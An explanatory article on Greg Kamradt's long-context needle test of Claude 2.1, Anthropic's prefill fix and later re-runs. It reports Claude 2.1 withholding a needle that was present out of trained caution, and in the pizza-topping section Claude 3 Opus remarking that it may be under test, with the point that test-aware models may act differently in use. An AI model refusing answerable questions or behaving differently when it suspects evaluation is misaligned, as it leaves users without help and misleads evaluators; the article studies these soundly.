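# Greg Kamradt's long-context test of Claude 2.1 and Anthropic's reply

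## Kamradt's test and what he concluded from it

In November 2023 Greg Kamradt, an AI practitioner and entrepreneur, tested Claude 2.1, a language model that the AI company Anthropic had just released. He hid a single sentence in long documents, varying its position, and found that the model often failed to report it. Anthropic replied in December that the model tended not to use a sentence so out of place, and that adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy from 27% to 98%.

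Language models read text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. The question, the instructions and any documents the user wants it to consider must all fit inside. Someone with a 500-page contract and a model with a 300-page window has to cut the contract up and decide which pieces to send. In principle, a longer window removes the need for this, and buyers can compare models by window length.

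### A 200,000-token window

In the autumn of 2023 that number was a selling point. Claude had led with 100,000 tokens until 6 November, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo with a window of 128,000, room for more than 300 pages. The developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that Claude had lost "one of its key differentiators". Anthropic retook the lead on 21 November with Claude 2.1, which had a window of 200,000 tokens. In *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023), the company put this at roughly 150,000 words or more than 500 pages, and invited users to upload entire codebases, financial filings or *The Iliad*. Engadget used the word count in its headline, *Anthropic's ChatGPT rival Claude can now analyze 150,000 words in one prompt*.

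Anthropic also reported that, on long documents, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than its predecessor and wrongly concluded that a document supported a claim three to four times less often. It said the new model was also more likely to admit uncertainty instead of guessing when asked hard factual questions with no document attached.

The company was franker in a technical supplement, the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Claude 2, for 200,000 tokens but had at first opened only 100,000 to users. It conceded that long windows in that first version "can be unreliable" and that models sometimes missed information midway through a text. The 2.1 update was supposed to improve the model's use of the full window "without making mistakes", a public claim that Kamradt was now testing. Anthropic also printed a table of its own recall tests at several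 lengths, with recall meaning the share of trials in which the model reports the hidden fact correctly.

The weakness was already known. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the company Samaya AI published *Lost in the Middle* in July 2023. According to The Decoder's article *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, the paper found that language models retrieve information best from the beginning and end of a document and tend to overlook the middle, more so as the input grows.

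### How the test worked

Kamradt first ran his test on GPT-4 Turbo, on 8 November. Anthropic then gave him early access to Claude 2.1 and credits towards the bill so that he could repeat it. He announced the results on launch day in a post whose opening DailyAI (2023) reproduced. *Claude 2.1 (200K Context Window) Benchmarks*, a digest of his findings by the software vendor Bito, reports that he described Anthropic's role as purely logistical. The results did not flatter Anthropic, so the credits are a weak reason to distrust them.

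Kamradt (2023) published the code for the test in *Needle In A Haystack*. The script fills a target length, say 101,000 tokens, with essays by Paul Graham, a programmer and start-up investor. This long text is the haystack. The script then inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth, where 0% is the top of the text and 100% the bottom. At 50% depth, the needle has about 50,000 tokens of essays on either side. Kamradt's needle was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The model receives the whole text and a question about what to do in San Francisco, with an instruction to answer only from the text. A second model, GPT-4, grades the answer. The script then repeats the test with a different depth or length.

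The question may not have matched the needle word for word. In *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had adapted Kamradt's code asked for the "most fun" thing to do, while the needle names the "best" thing, a difference most people would not notice when answering.

For Claude 2.1 Kamradt used 35 lengths, from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens in steps of about 6,000, and 35 depths. Each of the 1,225 combinations is a cell in his chart. The depths follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, which bunches them towards the two ends of the text. On his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, the first few depths are 0%, 0.89%, 1.19% and 1.60%, while only seven fall in the middle half of the text. Twenty of the 35 lie within 9% of one end or the other. Because 57% of the trials fall in about 17% of the text, a plain average over the chart is not the chance of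 finding a sentence at a random position.

The number of trials per cell is less certain. Kamradt's script allows repeats, and in the slides he mentions doubled runs at the longer lengths for GPT-4 Turbo but none for Claude 2.1. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, lists Claude 2.1 at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, one pass through 1,225 prompts averaging some 100,000 tokens would cost about $985. Kamradt put his total cost at about $1,000, which would cover only one trial per cell.

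One trial gives almost no information about recall at its position. A model that finds the needle there half the time will pass a single trial half the time, so a failed cell beside a passed one is no evidence that the two positions differ. The 35 trials at each length are enough to estimate a recall of around 50% to within about 17 points either way, if the trials are independent, and the chart as a whole gives overall recall to within two or three points. The broad trend is therefore reliable, though its exact shape is uncertain. More repeats would have made the shape more precise, but the results would still have covered only one needle, one question and one author's essays.

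### Results by length and depth

Kamradt's one-line summary on the slide is that Claude 2.1's recall fell progressively as the text grew. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*, the decline starts at about 24,000 tokens, an eighth of the advertised window, and becomes steep above 90,000. At the full 200,000 tokens, the model still reported the needle when it was placed at some depths.

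Accounts of recall near the bottom of the text contradict each other. The blogger Nils Durner, in *Claude 2.1*, relayed a commenter's remark that recall there was "basically 0%". Dhinakaran and Jolley (2024), in *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, described the same chart as showing that recall generally improved towards the bottom, with a perfect score when the needle was the very first sentence. Durner quotes Kamradt himself as saying that from about 90,000 tokens recall at the bottom "started to get increasingly worse". But Bito's paraphrase says Kamradt also found near-perfect recall at the very top and bottom, and worse recall in the upper part of the text than in the lower.

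These statements are consistent if "the bottom" means the lower part of the text in the first and the very end in the second. The chart's last two depths are 99.10% and 100%, and at full length 99.10% already puts the needle 1,800 tokens from the end. So the commenter's zero is wrong for the final position. In the rest of the lower part, the model did increasingly badly once the text passed 90,000 tokens, though generally still better than in the upper part.

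The earlier run on GPT-4 Turbo used the same essays and needle on a coarser grid.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of run | 8 November 2023 | 21 November 2023 |
| Longest text | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Lengths × depths | 15 × 15 (225 cells) | 35 × 35 (1,225 cells) |
| Trials per cell | one, doubled at longer lengths | one, judging by the cost |
| Where recall fell | above about 73,000 tokens, in the upper half of the text | progressively with length; in the lower part from about 90,000 tokens |

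GPT-4 Turbo did much better, averaging about 93% across the chart. Only 27 of its 225 cells were below 100%, and seven of those were at zero. Some cells read 55%, 65% or 85%. Two pass-or-fail trials can average only 0%, 50% or 100%, so the judge model must have been giving partial marks. Kamradt's slide puts the weak region at depths of 10% to 50%, while The Decoder puts it at 7% to 50%. This only partly matches *Lost in the Middle*. The model did well at both ends of the text, as the earlier paper would predict, but its weak region lay between the opening and the midpoint, and it did well in the third quarter.

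The two averages are not directly comparable, because thirteen of the 35 lengths in Claude 2.1's run are longer than anything GPT-4 Turbo could accept, and the two runs tested different depths. The tokens also differ. Durner ran the English text of an EU regulation through both companies' tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and found Anthropic's about 12% less efficient. At that rate, 90,000 of Claude's tokens hold about as much text as 80,000 of OpenAI's. He warned that he had done the sums quickly, but the gap between a 128,000-token window and a 200,000-token one was clearly smaller than it looked.

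Others tested GPT-4 Turbo in the same weeks. The Decoder reported that Shawn Wang had also found retrieval most reliable at the start of a document, with a sharp decline after it. The forum user who had adapted Kamradt's code got a very different result. He concentrated on lengths from 60,000 to 120,000 tokens and depths from 20% to 80%, where Kamradt's chart had most of its failures, and GPT-4 Turbo found the needle in all 49 combinations. When he left the needle out, the model answered that it could not find the information. He mainly suspected a difference in software, because he had sent his prompts directly to OpenAI, while the original code went through LangChain, a library that assembles prompts for developers. Nobody on the thread confirmed that this was the cause. Forty-nine trials are few, but the contrast suggests that details of the set-up that neither chart shows can change the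 result substantially.

### What Kamradt concluded

Kamradt addressed his conclusions to people who build software on these models. The first was that retrieval is not guaranteed, so developers should not assume that a model will find a fact just because the fact is in the prompt. Of his conclusions, this one is the least vulnerable to statistical objections. A handful of failures would have been enough to support it, and he had hundreds, on a question that a person with a search function could answer in seconds.

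He also concluded that less context means more accuracy. The test's design supports this conclusion because the needle, the question and the judge stayed the same while the length and depth changed. The sandwich sentence was as foreign to Paul Graham's essays at 1,000 tokens as at 200,000, so its oddness alone cannot explain why accuracy fell as the text grew longer.

Facts at the very beginning and in the second half of a document were also recalled better. This is his least well-supported finding, since it compares regions of the chart with few trials in each, and for Claude 2.1 the advantage of the second half shrank as the text got longer.

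He also advised experimenting with the prompt and running A/B tests, which compare two versions on the same task, because wording could change retrieval accuracy significantly. He added that a different question or different background text might change the results too. He had not varied the prompt himself, and Anthropic based its reply on prompt wording two weeks later. For a more rigorous test, he suggested key-value retrieval, in which the text contains labelled entries and the model has to return the entry under a given label. Success on that task depends much less on whether the model judges a sentence to be relevant or trustworthy.

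### Early objections and the press

Durner raised two objections almost immediately. One was that the needle was unrelated to the haystack. He thought this was a reasonable model of retrieval-augmented generation, where a program searches a collection for passages and pastes them into the prompt, often with a lot of irrelevant text. For other uses, he argued, a model that ignores the irrelevant text might be doing what its user wants.

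There is a reason to choose an odd needle, however, because a test of recall needs a fact that the model cannot supply from memory. This is hard to ensure. When Anthropic built its own long-context test earlier that autumn, it had Claude write the questions, and some of them could be answered without the document. Nobody could guess the sandwich in Dolores Park, but an invented detail about one of Graham's own subjects, such as start-ups, would have been just as hard to guess and far less out of place. Durner's objection therefore applies to this needle, even if it fails against made-up needles in general.

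His other complaint was that GPT-4 had marked the answers with no human check. Deciding whether a short reply mentions a sandwich in a park is very easy, and marking errors are unlikely to have produced a slope across 1,225 trials. But a low mark doesn't show how the model failed. It might have said that the text contains no answer, invented one, or repeated the needle and then declined to endorse it. The first two are equally useless to a developer who needs the fact, but the third may be good enough. Kamradt put the original results in his repository, where other people could at least examine them.

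Press reactions differed. DailyAI thought the model "still pretty impressive". The Decoder was much more critical than Kamradt, and judged retrieval from the larger windows "basically useless" wherever reliability matters. It advised developers to give models 8,000 to 16,000 tokens at a time, even when 200,000 would fit, or to use a vector database, which stores passages by meaning and fetches the ones closest to a query.

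The advice was sound on cost. At $8 per million tokens, one question put to a full window cost $1.60, compared with about 13 cents for 16,000 tokens. On accuracy, the advice went further than the evidence supported. Two weeks earlier, The Decoder had itself cautioned that the first tests of GPT-4 Turbo, including Kamradt's, were not yet statistically significant, and the Claude 2.1 run, though much larger, still relied on a single sentence. Splitting a document also risks the search step fetching the wrong piece, in which case the model never sees the fact. Kamradt had not run a search tool on the same essays, so his chart does not show how often that would happen.

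## Anthropic's explanation and its one-line change to the prompt

Anthropic replied on 6 December 2023 in a blog post, *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. It accepted that the model had failed Kamradt's test but gave a different reason for the failure. It said Claude 2.1 could find the sandwich sentence in a long text but tended not to base an answer on it, because the sentence had nothing to do with the essays around it. Anthropic called this tendency reluctance. It led the model to say that the document contained no answer when it did.

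### Why a cautious model would fail

Anthropic traced the reluctance to Claude 2.1's training data, which was meant to reduce inaccuracies, partly by teaching the model to decline when a document lacks the information to justify an answer. Anthropic believed that this had made the model "less likely to answer questions based on an out of place sentence". *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, an issue of the language writer Mignon Fogarty's newsletter AI Sidequest, quotes the passage.

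The launch figures fit this explanation, because one change in training could have produced both the improvement in those figures and Kamradt's poor results. A model that answers from a document can wrongly accept a claim that the document does not support, or wrongly reject one that it does. Training the model to require more evidence should make the first mistake rarer and the second more common. In Anthropic's launch figures, the first had become three to four times rarer. Kamradt's test could detect only the second, because his needle was always present.

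The other launch figure, 30% fewer incorrect answers, is weaker support, because a model can give fewer wrong answers by answering less often. Claude 2.1 was more willing than Claude 2.0 to admit uncertainty. Anthropic also cautioned that its tests of faithfulness to long documents were "still in early stages of development". Neither launch figure measures how often Claude 2.1 declined to answer questions that a document did answer, which is the evidence most needed to support the explanation. Running the same needle test on Claude 2.0 would have directly tested whether the new training was the cause.

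### The sandwich and the invented holiday

Kamradt's needle named the *best* thing to do in San Francisco, but according to Anthropic, he asked the model for the *most fun* thing. In a typical failure, the model replied that the essay gave no definitive answer. Dhinakaran and Jolley write that he asked for the best thing, but the forum user who had adapted Kamradt's code also had "most fun", so Anthropic's version is probably right.

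The model's reply is literally correct, since the best way to spend an afternoon need not be the most fun. But it is a poor reply, because anyone who asked that question would want to hear about the sandwich. The model could have quoted the sentence and pointed out the difference in wording.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*, Anthropic's researchers also made up their own example by inserting a line into the middle of a legal text. The line declared 21 November, the date of Claude 2.1's launch and of Kamradt's chart, "National Needle Hunting Day". When a user asked about the holiday, the model refused to recognise it.

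Caution is easier to defend in the holiday case than in the sandwich case. A lawyer who found that line in a statute would suspect a mistake or a prank, and would not want an assistant to report the holiday as law. The San Francisco question carried no such risk, because Kamradt had told the model to answer only from the text, so repeating the recommendation would not have committed it to any view about San Francisco. The holiday example also illustrates the behaviour but, as a single case, does not show how often it occurs.

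### One line at the start of the answer

Anthropic's fix was to write the first words of the model's answer for it. Willison (2023), in *6th December 2023*, gives the exact text added at the end of the prompt, which is the label that opens the model's turn followed by "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The two prompts compare as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Kamradt's version | Anthropic's version |
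|---|---|---|
| Document | the essays, with the needle inside | the same |
| Question | the most fun thing to do in San Francisco | the same |
| Instruction | answer only from the document | the same |
| Start of the answer | blank, so the model chooses its first word | "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" |

Developers call such an opening a prefill. The model treats it as the start of its own answer and continues from there, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains. The company also recommends the technique for more routine purposes, such as skipping a preamble or forcing the output into a data format.

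It works because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything in the answer so far. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

P(*a*₁ … *a*ₙ | *x*) = P(*a*₁ | *x*) × P(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *x*, *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)

With the original prompt, the answer depends heavily on the first factor. If the model begins with "Unfortunately", it will probably refuse and leave out the needle. With a prefill *p*, the probability of the first token is P(*a*₁ | *x*, *p*). After a colon that introduces a quotation, "Unfortunately" is unlikely, and the opening of a sentence from the essays is likely. Once the model has copied the first few words of the needle, it usually copies the rest. If it doubts that the sentence answers the question, it can say so only afterwards, when the response already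 includes the sandwich and the park for the judge model to find.

Dhinakaran and Jolley call the line a ten-word instruction (it has nine words without the label), but it differs from an instruction, which a model can disregard, because the model cannot take back words already in its answer. People using the ordinary chatbot could not write in the model's turn, so The Decoder suggested that they ask Claude to begin its reply with the sentence, which should have a similar effect.

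Not every model accepts a prefill. In *Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor noted that OpenAI's chat format did not allow prefills, so nobody could try the same fix on GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 4.6 and later versions do not support prefills either, according to Agno's software release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

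Other researchers have nevertheless used the same technique in needle tests. *CriticalKV* (2025), a paper on reducing the memory that long prompts use, describes hiding "magic numbers" in Paul Graham's essays and starting the answer with "The special magic number for", the relevant keyword and a few more words. The stated purpose is to prevent models from refusing to answer. Refusals were therefore a known problem in such tests well after Claude 2.1, which makes Anthropic's diagnosis more believable.

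### From 27% to 98%

Adding the line raised Claude 2.1's accuracy on the out-of-place sentence from 27% to 98%.

Accounts differ on where the 27% came from. Dhinakaran and Jolley say it was the overall score in Kamradt's original test. Willison attributes both figures to Anthropic's own evaluation, and AI Sidequest also reports that Anthropic redid the experiment. Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, give no average for Claude 2.1.

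The shape of Kamradt's chart suggests that 27% is too low to be his average. Recall began to decline at about 24,000 tokens and fell steeply only above 90,000. If recall was perfect at the five lengths up to 24,000 tokens and zero at all nineteen lengths above 90,000, it would have to average about 40% at the eleven lengths in between to bring the overall average to 27%. Because the model did find something above 90,000 tokens, the middle figure would have to be lower still, which would mean that recall collapsed well before the steep decline began.

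The 27% is therefore more likely to come from Anthropic's own re-run of the test with the original prompt. If so, the comparison is fairer than one with Kamradt's average as the baseline, because the same team presumably produced both numbers with the same software and marking. Anthropic's baseline would also be worse than Kamradt's result, perhaps because the set-up differed.

Anthropic got the 98% figure with one needle and one prompt. Dhinakaran and Jolley tried the added line with a different needle and found a clear improvement, but they could not reproduce Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports a later needle test in which Claude 2.1 averaged 94.5% across all lengths and 92.7% at 200,000 tokens.

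### Sentences that belonged in the document

Anthropic also asked about sentences that were originally in the essays. This tests its explanation better than the prefill does, because it changes the supposed cause of the refusals. If the model refuses to answer because a sentence looks out of place, it should do well on sentences that belong. AI Sidequest reports that the problem largely disappeared when the sentence was a natural part of the text.

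The Decoder adds that the prefill improved results on these sentences too. Plushcap's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, a summary of Anthropic's post, mentions an accuracy of 90–95% "in some cases" without saying which. Since Claude scored 98% on the out-of-place sentence, the range most probably refers to the sentences that belonged in the text.

On that reading, the model must have missed some of these sentences under the original prompt, since the added line helped. Reluctance towards odd sentences cannot fully explain those misses. Even with the added line, the model did slightly worse on sentences that belonged in the essays than on the sandwich sentence, possibly because an odd sentence is easier to pick out. Nothing else in the essays is likely to be about sandwiches in Dolores Park, while a detail about a start-up has many similar sentences around it.

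Dhinakaran and Jolley merge the two experiments. They write that Anthropic both changed the needle to suit the essays and edited the prompt, and that together these changes raised the score from 27% to 98%. In The Decoder's account, both figures are for the out-of-place sentence, and only the prompt changed. If the needle had changed too, nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the added line rather than from an easier question.

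### Quoting first, in September

Anthropic already had reason to think that quoting before answering would help. Its *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (September 2023) tested Claude on a US government document dated after the end of the model's training data. Anthropic cut the document into sections, had Claude write multiple-choice questions about each one, and shuffled the sections into new texts of roughly 75,000 and 90,000 tokens. In half of the set-ups, Anthropic instructed Claude to copy relevant quotations into a scratchpad, a space for working notes, before choosing an answer.

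Most of the trials used Claude Instant, a smaller and faster model, and the scratchpad of quotations helped it in every direct comparison. For Claude 2, the company compared only the plain prompt with the best combination, which also included worked examples. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.1%, which means 36% fewer errors, but the improvement can't be attributed to the quotations alone.

A gain of about two percentage points is far smaller than the 71 points of December. The difference in format may explain much of this, because a multiple-choice question gives a model little room to refuse. The questions also concerned material that belonged in the document, and under those conditions Claude 2 already scored nearly 94% without help. That fits Anthropic's later claim that Claude 2.1 failed the sandwich question more from reluctance to answer than from poor recall. The evidence is indirect,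 however, because the test used an earlier model and texts less than half as long as Kamradt's longest, and the model could have guessed some answers correctly.

Anthropic's later *Long context window tips*, written for the Claude 3 models, still recommends asking for relevant quotations first, but also recommends telling the model to write "No relevant quotes" if it finds none. The December line did not give the model that option, so some readers worried that it would encourage invented answers.

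### How people took the reply

Several newsletters accepted Anthropic's explanation. Fogarty told her readers she now felt better about recommending the long context window, though she noted that this was what Anthropic wanted people to conclude. AI Collections' *Prompt technique to skyrocket Claude's accuracy* repeated the explanation without questioning it.

*Anthropic says "skill issue"* (2023), from AI News, a daily digest of online AI discussions, was more mocking. "Skill issue" is gamers' slang for blaming the player instead of the game. The joke was a little unfair, since Anthropic had blamed its own training data, but it had a point because the model had not changed and developers now had to know about the line and add it themselves.

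The Decoder grouped the line with other odd prompts that improve results, such as telling Google's PaLM 2 to take a deep breath before a maths problem. It doubted that the fix would work beyond the scenario Anthropic had tested. The first poster in a thread on OpenAI's forum compared the line to "Let's think step by step", a phrase that prompts models to write out their reasoning. He wanted to see the experiment repeated on OpenAI's models and with other wordings. Another contributor stressed that Anthropic's post was about reluctance to respond, not retrieval accuracy. A third replied that the two are hard to separate from outside, because a model may say that it cannot do something when it actually does not have the answer.

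Kamradt does not appear to have answered Anthropic in public, though he had already told developers in November that the wording of a prompt could change retrieval accuracy significantly. On 15 December Aparna Dhinakaran, a co-founder of the software company Arize, announced what she called a "much more rigorous test" and thanked Kamradt for letting her team build on his work. The data scientist Whiting (2023), who reproduced her post, expected Anthropic to "find a way to improve or challenge the results", but thought GPT-4 Turbo was the clear winner.

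## Did the added line show that Claude 2.1 could recall the sentence?

With the added line, Claude 2.1 could recall the sandwich sentence in nearly every trial, since it reported the sentence 98% of the time and could not have guessed it. It is less clear whether the model had also found the sentence when it failed under the original prompt, because the line may have changed how the model searched as well as how readily it answered.

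### Three causes of a miss

An answer to the original prompt could have been scored as a miss for three reasons. Claude may not have found the needle, it may have found it but declined to use it, which is Anthropic's explanation, or it may have given an acceptable answer that the judge model marked wrong. Dhinakaran and Jolley raise the last possibility, suggesting that Claude may have identified the sandwich correctly and then explained at length that it could not confirm the claim.

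| Cause of the miss | Likely reply to the original prompt | Effect of the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Needle not found | the text has no answer | the model copies some other sentence, and the score stays low |
| Needle found, model declines | the text gives no definitive answer | the model copies the needle, and the score rises |
| Acceptable answer, marked wrong | the sandwich, with doubts attached | the model copies the needle word for word, and the score rises |

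The jump from 27% to 98% would be strong evidence against the first cause only if the added line left the search unchanged. That is doubtful, because the model draws on the whole text again for each token, and the words "most relevant sentence" influence what it picks out. In September 2023, Anthropic itself had recommended having the model quote from the text before answering to improve recall.

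A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the chance that the model finds the needle, *w* the chance that it then withholds it, and *m* the chance that the judge marks an acceptable answer wrong. The expected score is

score = *r* × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *m*)

If the added line reduces *w* and *m* to zero and does not affect *r*, then *r* is 0.98, and under the original prompt the model withheld the sentence, or the judge mismarked the answer, in about 72% of the trials in which the model had found it. But if the line also improved the search, *r* under the original prompt could have been as low as 0.27, with no reluctance. The two scores are consistent with both cases and everything in between. Any recall score applies only to the prompt used. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) reports the same dependence in needle tests on nine models from other companies.

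In the typical failed reply, Claude 2.1 wrote that the essay gave no definitive answer. It could have written the same thing without ever finding the needle, so this reply doesn't show whether it missed the sentence or found it and declined to use it. A count of the refusals that mentioned Dolores Park would have been much better evidence.

### Arize's re-run with random numbers

Arize, Dhinakaran's company, sells tools for evaluating language models. Its full account of the re-run appeared in February 2024. The re-run used a random number instead of the sandwich and changed it with every trial so that the model could not benefit from a stored answer. Arize's forum post *Enhancements in Random Number Quiz for Improved Evals Performance* adds that the numbers began at seven digits and that each question named a random city. A program then searched the reply for the number, so no judge model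 was involved.

This design largely removes the third cause. A reply that gives the number and then expresses doubt about it still counts as a success, and there is no longer a mismatch between "most fun" in the question and "best" in the needle. Yet without the added line, Claude 2.1's results "did not stray far" from Kamradt's, so marking errors and the mismatch in wording can explain little of his chart. String matching can also make mistakes, since one wrong digit, or perhaps a comma between the thousands, would make a nearly perfect answer count as a miss.

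The team ran Claude 2.1 with both prompts. The added line cut its misses by 55%, from 165 to 74. In Anthropic's test, the line had cut misses by 97%, from 73% of trials to 2%.

Anthropic's article does not state the number of trials, so the misses are hard to convert into recall. Recall rose from 27% to 67% if Anthropic used the 15 × 15 grid from Kamradt's GPT-4 Turbo run, or from 87% to 94% if it used the 35 × 35 grid from his Claude 2.1 run. The smaller grid fits better with Anthropic's remark that its results without the line resembled Kamradt's, because 87% recall would have been far better than his chart showed. The 55% reduction in misses is the same on either grid if both prompts had the same number of trials.

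45% of the misses remained after the added line left the model little opportunity to refuse. In some of these the model may have miscopied digits, but in many it probably failed to find the number. Arize's evidence makes reluctance a plausible cause of about half the failures, while Anthropic's figures suggest it caused nearly all of them.

Arize had a commercial reason to publish, and the article promotes both its evaluation library and continual evaluation of models. But it had no obvious stake in how well Claude did, and it released the code. A more serious weakness is that neither the article nor the forum post gives a result for Arize's separate test of how well the models recognised that they could not retrieve the number. That no-needle control was the part of the re-run most relevant to the doubts about Anthropic's line.

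### Thirty needles in place of one

*The Claude 3 Model Family* describes a broader test that Anthropic ran for the launch of its next models in March 2024. Each prompt used one of 30 needle-question pairs, drawn at random. Anthropic also used a second haystack, which mixed Wikipedia articles with legal, financial and medical documents. It ran 20 trials for each combination of length and depth, ten per haystack, compared with probably one per cell in Kamradt's chart.

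Every model's prompt included the added line, with "documents" in place of "context". Anthropic wrote that the line "improves recall by reducing refusals". Three months later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* repeated the older models' scores alongside a new model's, with a caption containing the phrase "modified prompt".

| Model | Average recall, all lengths | Average recall at 200,000 tokens |
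|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Across 30 needles and several kinds of document, Claude 2.1 still found more than 90% with its context window full. This is better evidence for Anthropic than the original 98%, which came from a single needle. A model that could not recall details from long texts would have failed with any prompt.

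The scores also show a weakness in recall that reluctance does not explain. With the same line and needles, Claude 2.1 missed 7.3% at full length, while Claude 3 Opus missed 1.7%. The small differences between Claude 2.1 and the two smaller Claude 3 models at that length may well be noise.

Anthropic published no scores for the same 30 needles without the added line. A second column of scores for the original prompt would have shown how much of the 94.5% depended on the line, and whether Claude 2.1 was unusually likely to decline to answer or other models also scored higher with the line.

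### Why would reluctance grow with length?

The sandwich sentence was equally out of place at every length, so its oddness alone cannot explain the decline in Kamradt's chart. If the model could nearly always find a needle at any length, as the 2024 scores suggest, the chance of withholding it (*w* above) must have risen from almost zero in short texts to well over half in long ones. Anthropic did not explain why it would rise.

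The needle is about 25 tokens long, so it makes up 2.5% of a 1,000-token text and roughly 0.01% of a 200,000-token text. A model trained to decline when a document lacks enough information might treat one stray remark in 500 pages as weaker support than the same remark on a single page, as a careful human reader might.

Another possibility is that finding the needle and declining to answer are part of the same process. Suppose the model answers only when the needle stands out from the rest of the text by more than some threshold. Longer texts contain more competing material, so the needle stands out less. Training the model to be cautious raises the threshold, while asking it to quote the most relevant sentence lowers it again. Such a model would do well on short texts, fail on many long ones and recover when given the added line, as Claude 2.1 did. If so, Kamradt was right that length weakened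 retrieval, and Anthropic was right that caution turned this weakness into refusals.

No published test of Claude 2.1 has separated these possibilities, but results from other models make it likely that length affected the search. GPT-4 Turbo also got worse as the text grew, though less severely. The database company Chroma later tested 18 models, including Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable with longer inputs even on simple tasks.

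Anthropic's explanation has more trouble accounting for the effect of the needle's depth. Reluctance could explain the good results at the very top and bottom, where the needle does not interrupt a passage and might pass for an epigraph or a closing note. But the needle interrupts the essays just as abruptly at 30% depth as at 70%, and Claude 2.1 generally did worse when it was in the upper part. In Arize's run, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were both weakest when the needle was near the beginning of a long text. Anthropic's training data cannot have caused that pattern in OpenAI's model, so the more natural explanation is that both models had trouble recalling facts in certain positions.

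### What happens when the needle is missing

Invented answers cannot have inflated the 98%, because they would not have named the sandwich and the park. They could be a problem, though, when the line is used on documents that may not contain the answer. A contributor to *Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting* described the line as the start of a statement "assumptive of locating the key part of the text", and the model has to write something after the colon. It could harmlessly quote an unrelated sentence and say that it doesn't answer the question, but it could also present that sentence as the answer or make one up.

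To measure the risk, a tester would run each prompt both with and without the needle. In the table below, the top row has Anthropic's results as counts out of 100. The numbers in the bottom row are hypothetical.

| 100 trials in each cell | Original prompt | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Needle present | 27 correct answers | 98 correct answers |
| Needle absent | 3 invented answers | 60 invented answers |

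For simplicity, this example assumes that all the remaining replies say that the answer is missing. If half of a user's documents contain the answer, Claude gives 30 answers in 200 trials with the original prompt, of which 27 (90%) are correct. With the added line, it gives 158, of which 98 (62%) are correct. The user gets far more correct answers, but each answer is less likely to be correct.

The trade-off becomes much worse when most documents don't contain the answer. A lawyer searching 1,000 contracts for a clause that appears in only 100 would be better off without the added line. The original prompt would give 27 correct answers and 27 invented ones. With the line, the prompt would give 98 correct answers and 540 invented ones, so only 15% of its answers would be right.

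If the line made Claude 2.1 invent an answer in only 5 of 100 trials, though, 95% of the answers it gave with the line would be correct in the first case and 69% in the second, both better than with the original prompt. Anthropic's two percentages fill only the top row, so a developer cannot tell from them which of these situations to expect.

The no-needle trials would also have helped with the dispute about recall. If Claude 2.1 had found the sandwich sentence but declined to use it, its refusals should have differed from its refusals when the sentence was absent, perhaps by being more hedged or by mentioning San Francisco. Identical refusals would have suggested that the model had not found the sentence. Anthropic could have marked the replies as it had for the launch of Claude 2.1, when it asked 150 factual questions without a document and counted incorrect answers separately from uncertain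 ones.

### The pizza topping

One reply from the 2024 test became better known than the scores. The needle was a sentence claiming that, according to an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association", figs, prosciutto and goat cheese made the most delicious pizza topping combination. Claude 3 Opus quoted the sentence in full, then wrote that it did not fit with documents about programming languages, start-ups and finding work you love, and that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

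Alex Albert of Anthropic posted the reply online. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, reprints his account. Albert called the model's "meta-awareness" very cool to see and thought the industry needed more realistic tests. Dharna and colleagues call the model's remark a weak form of meta-cognition and note that a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

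Opus's reply makes one part of Anthropic's explanation more believable, because it shows that a closely related model could notice that a needle was out of place. It also shows that a model can notice this and still answer. Opus gave the fact along with its doubts, which is what a user would have wanted from Claude 2.1.

Opus's reply is poor evidence about what happened inside Claude 2.1. Opus was a newer and more capable model, and Anthropic reported such remarks only "in certain instances". The prefill also committed Opus to quoting a sentence before it could express any doubts, so the reply cannot show whether those doubts would have led it to withhold the sentence under Kamradt's prompt.

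### Prefills since then

Later research complicates using prefills to find out what a model can do. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice that someone else has written part of their answer. They had GPT-5 write low-stakes questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice, let the model continue, and asked it whether the earlier text was its own.

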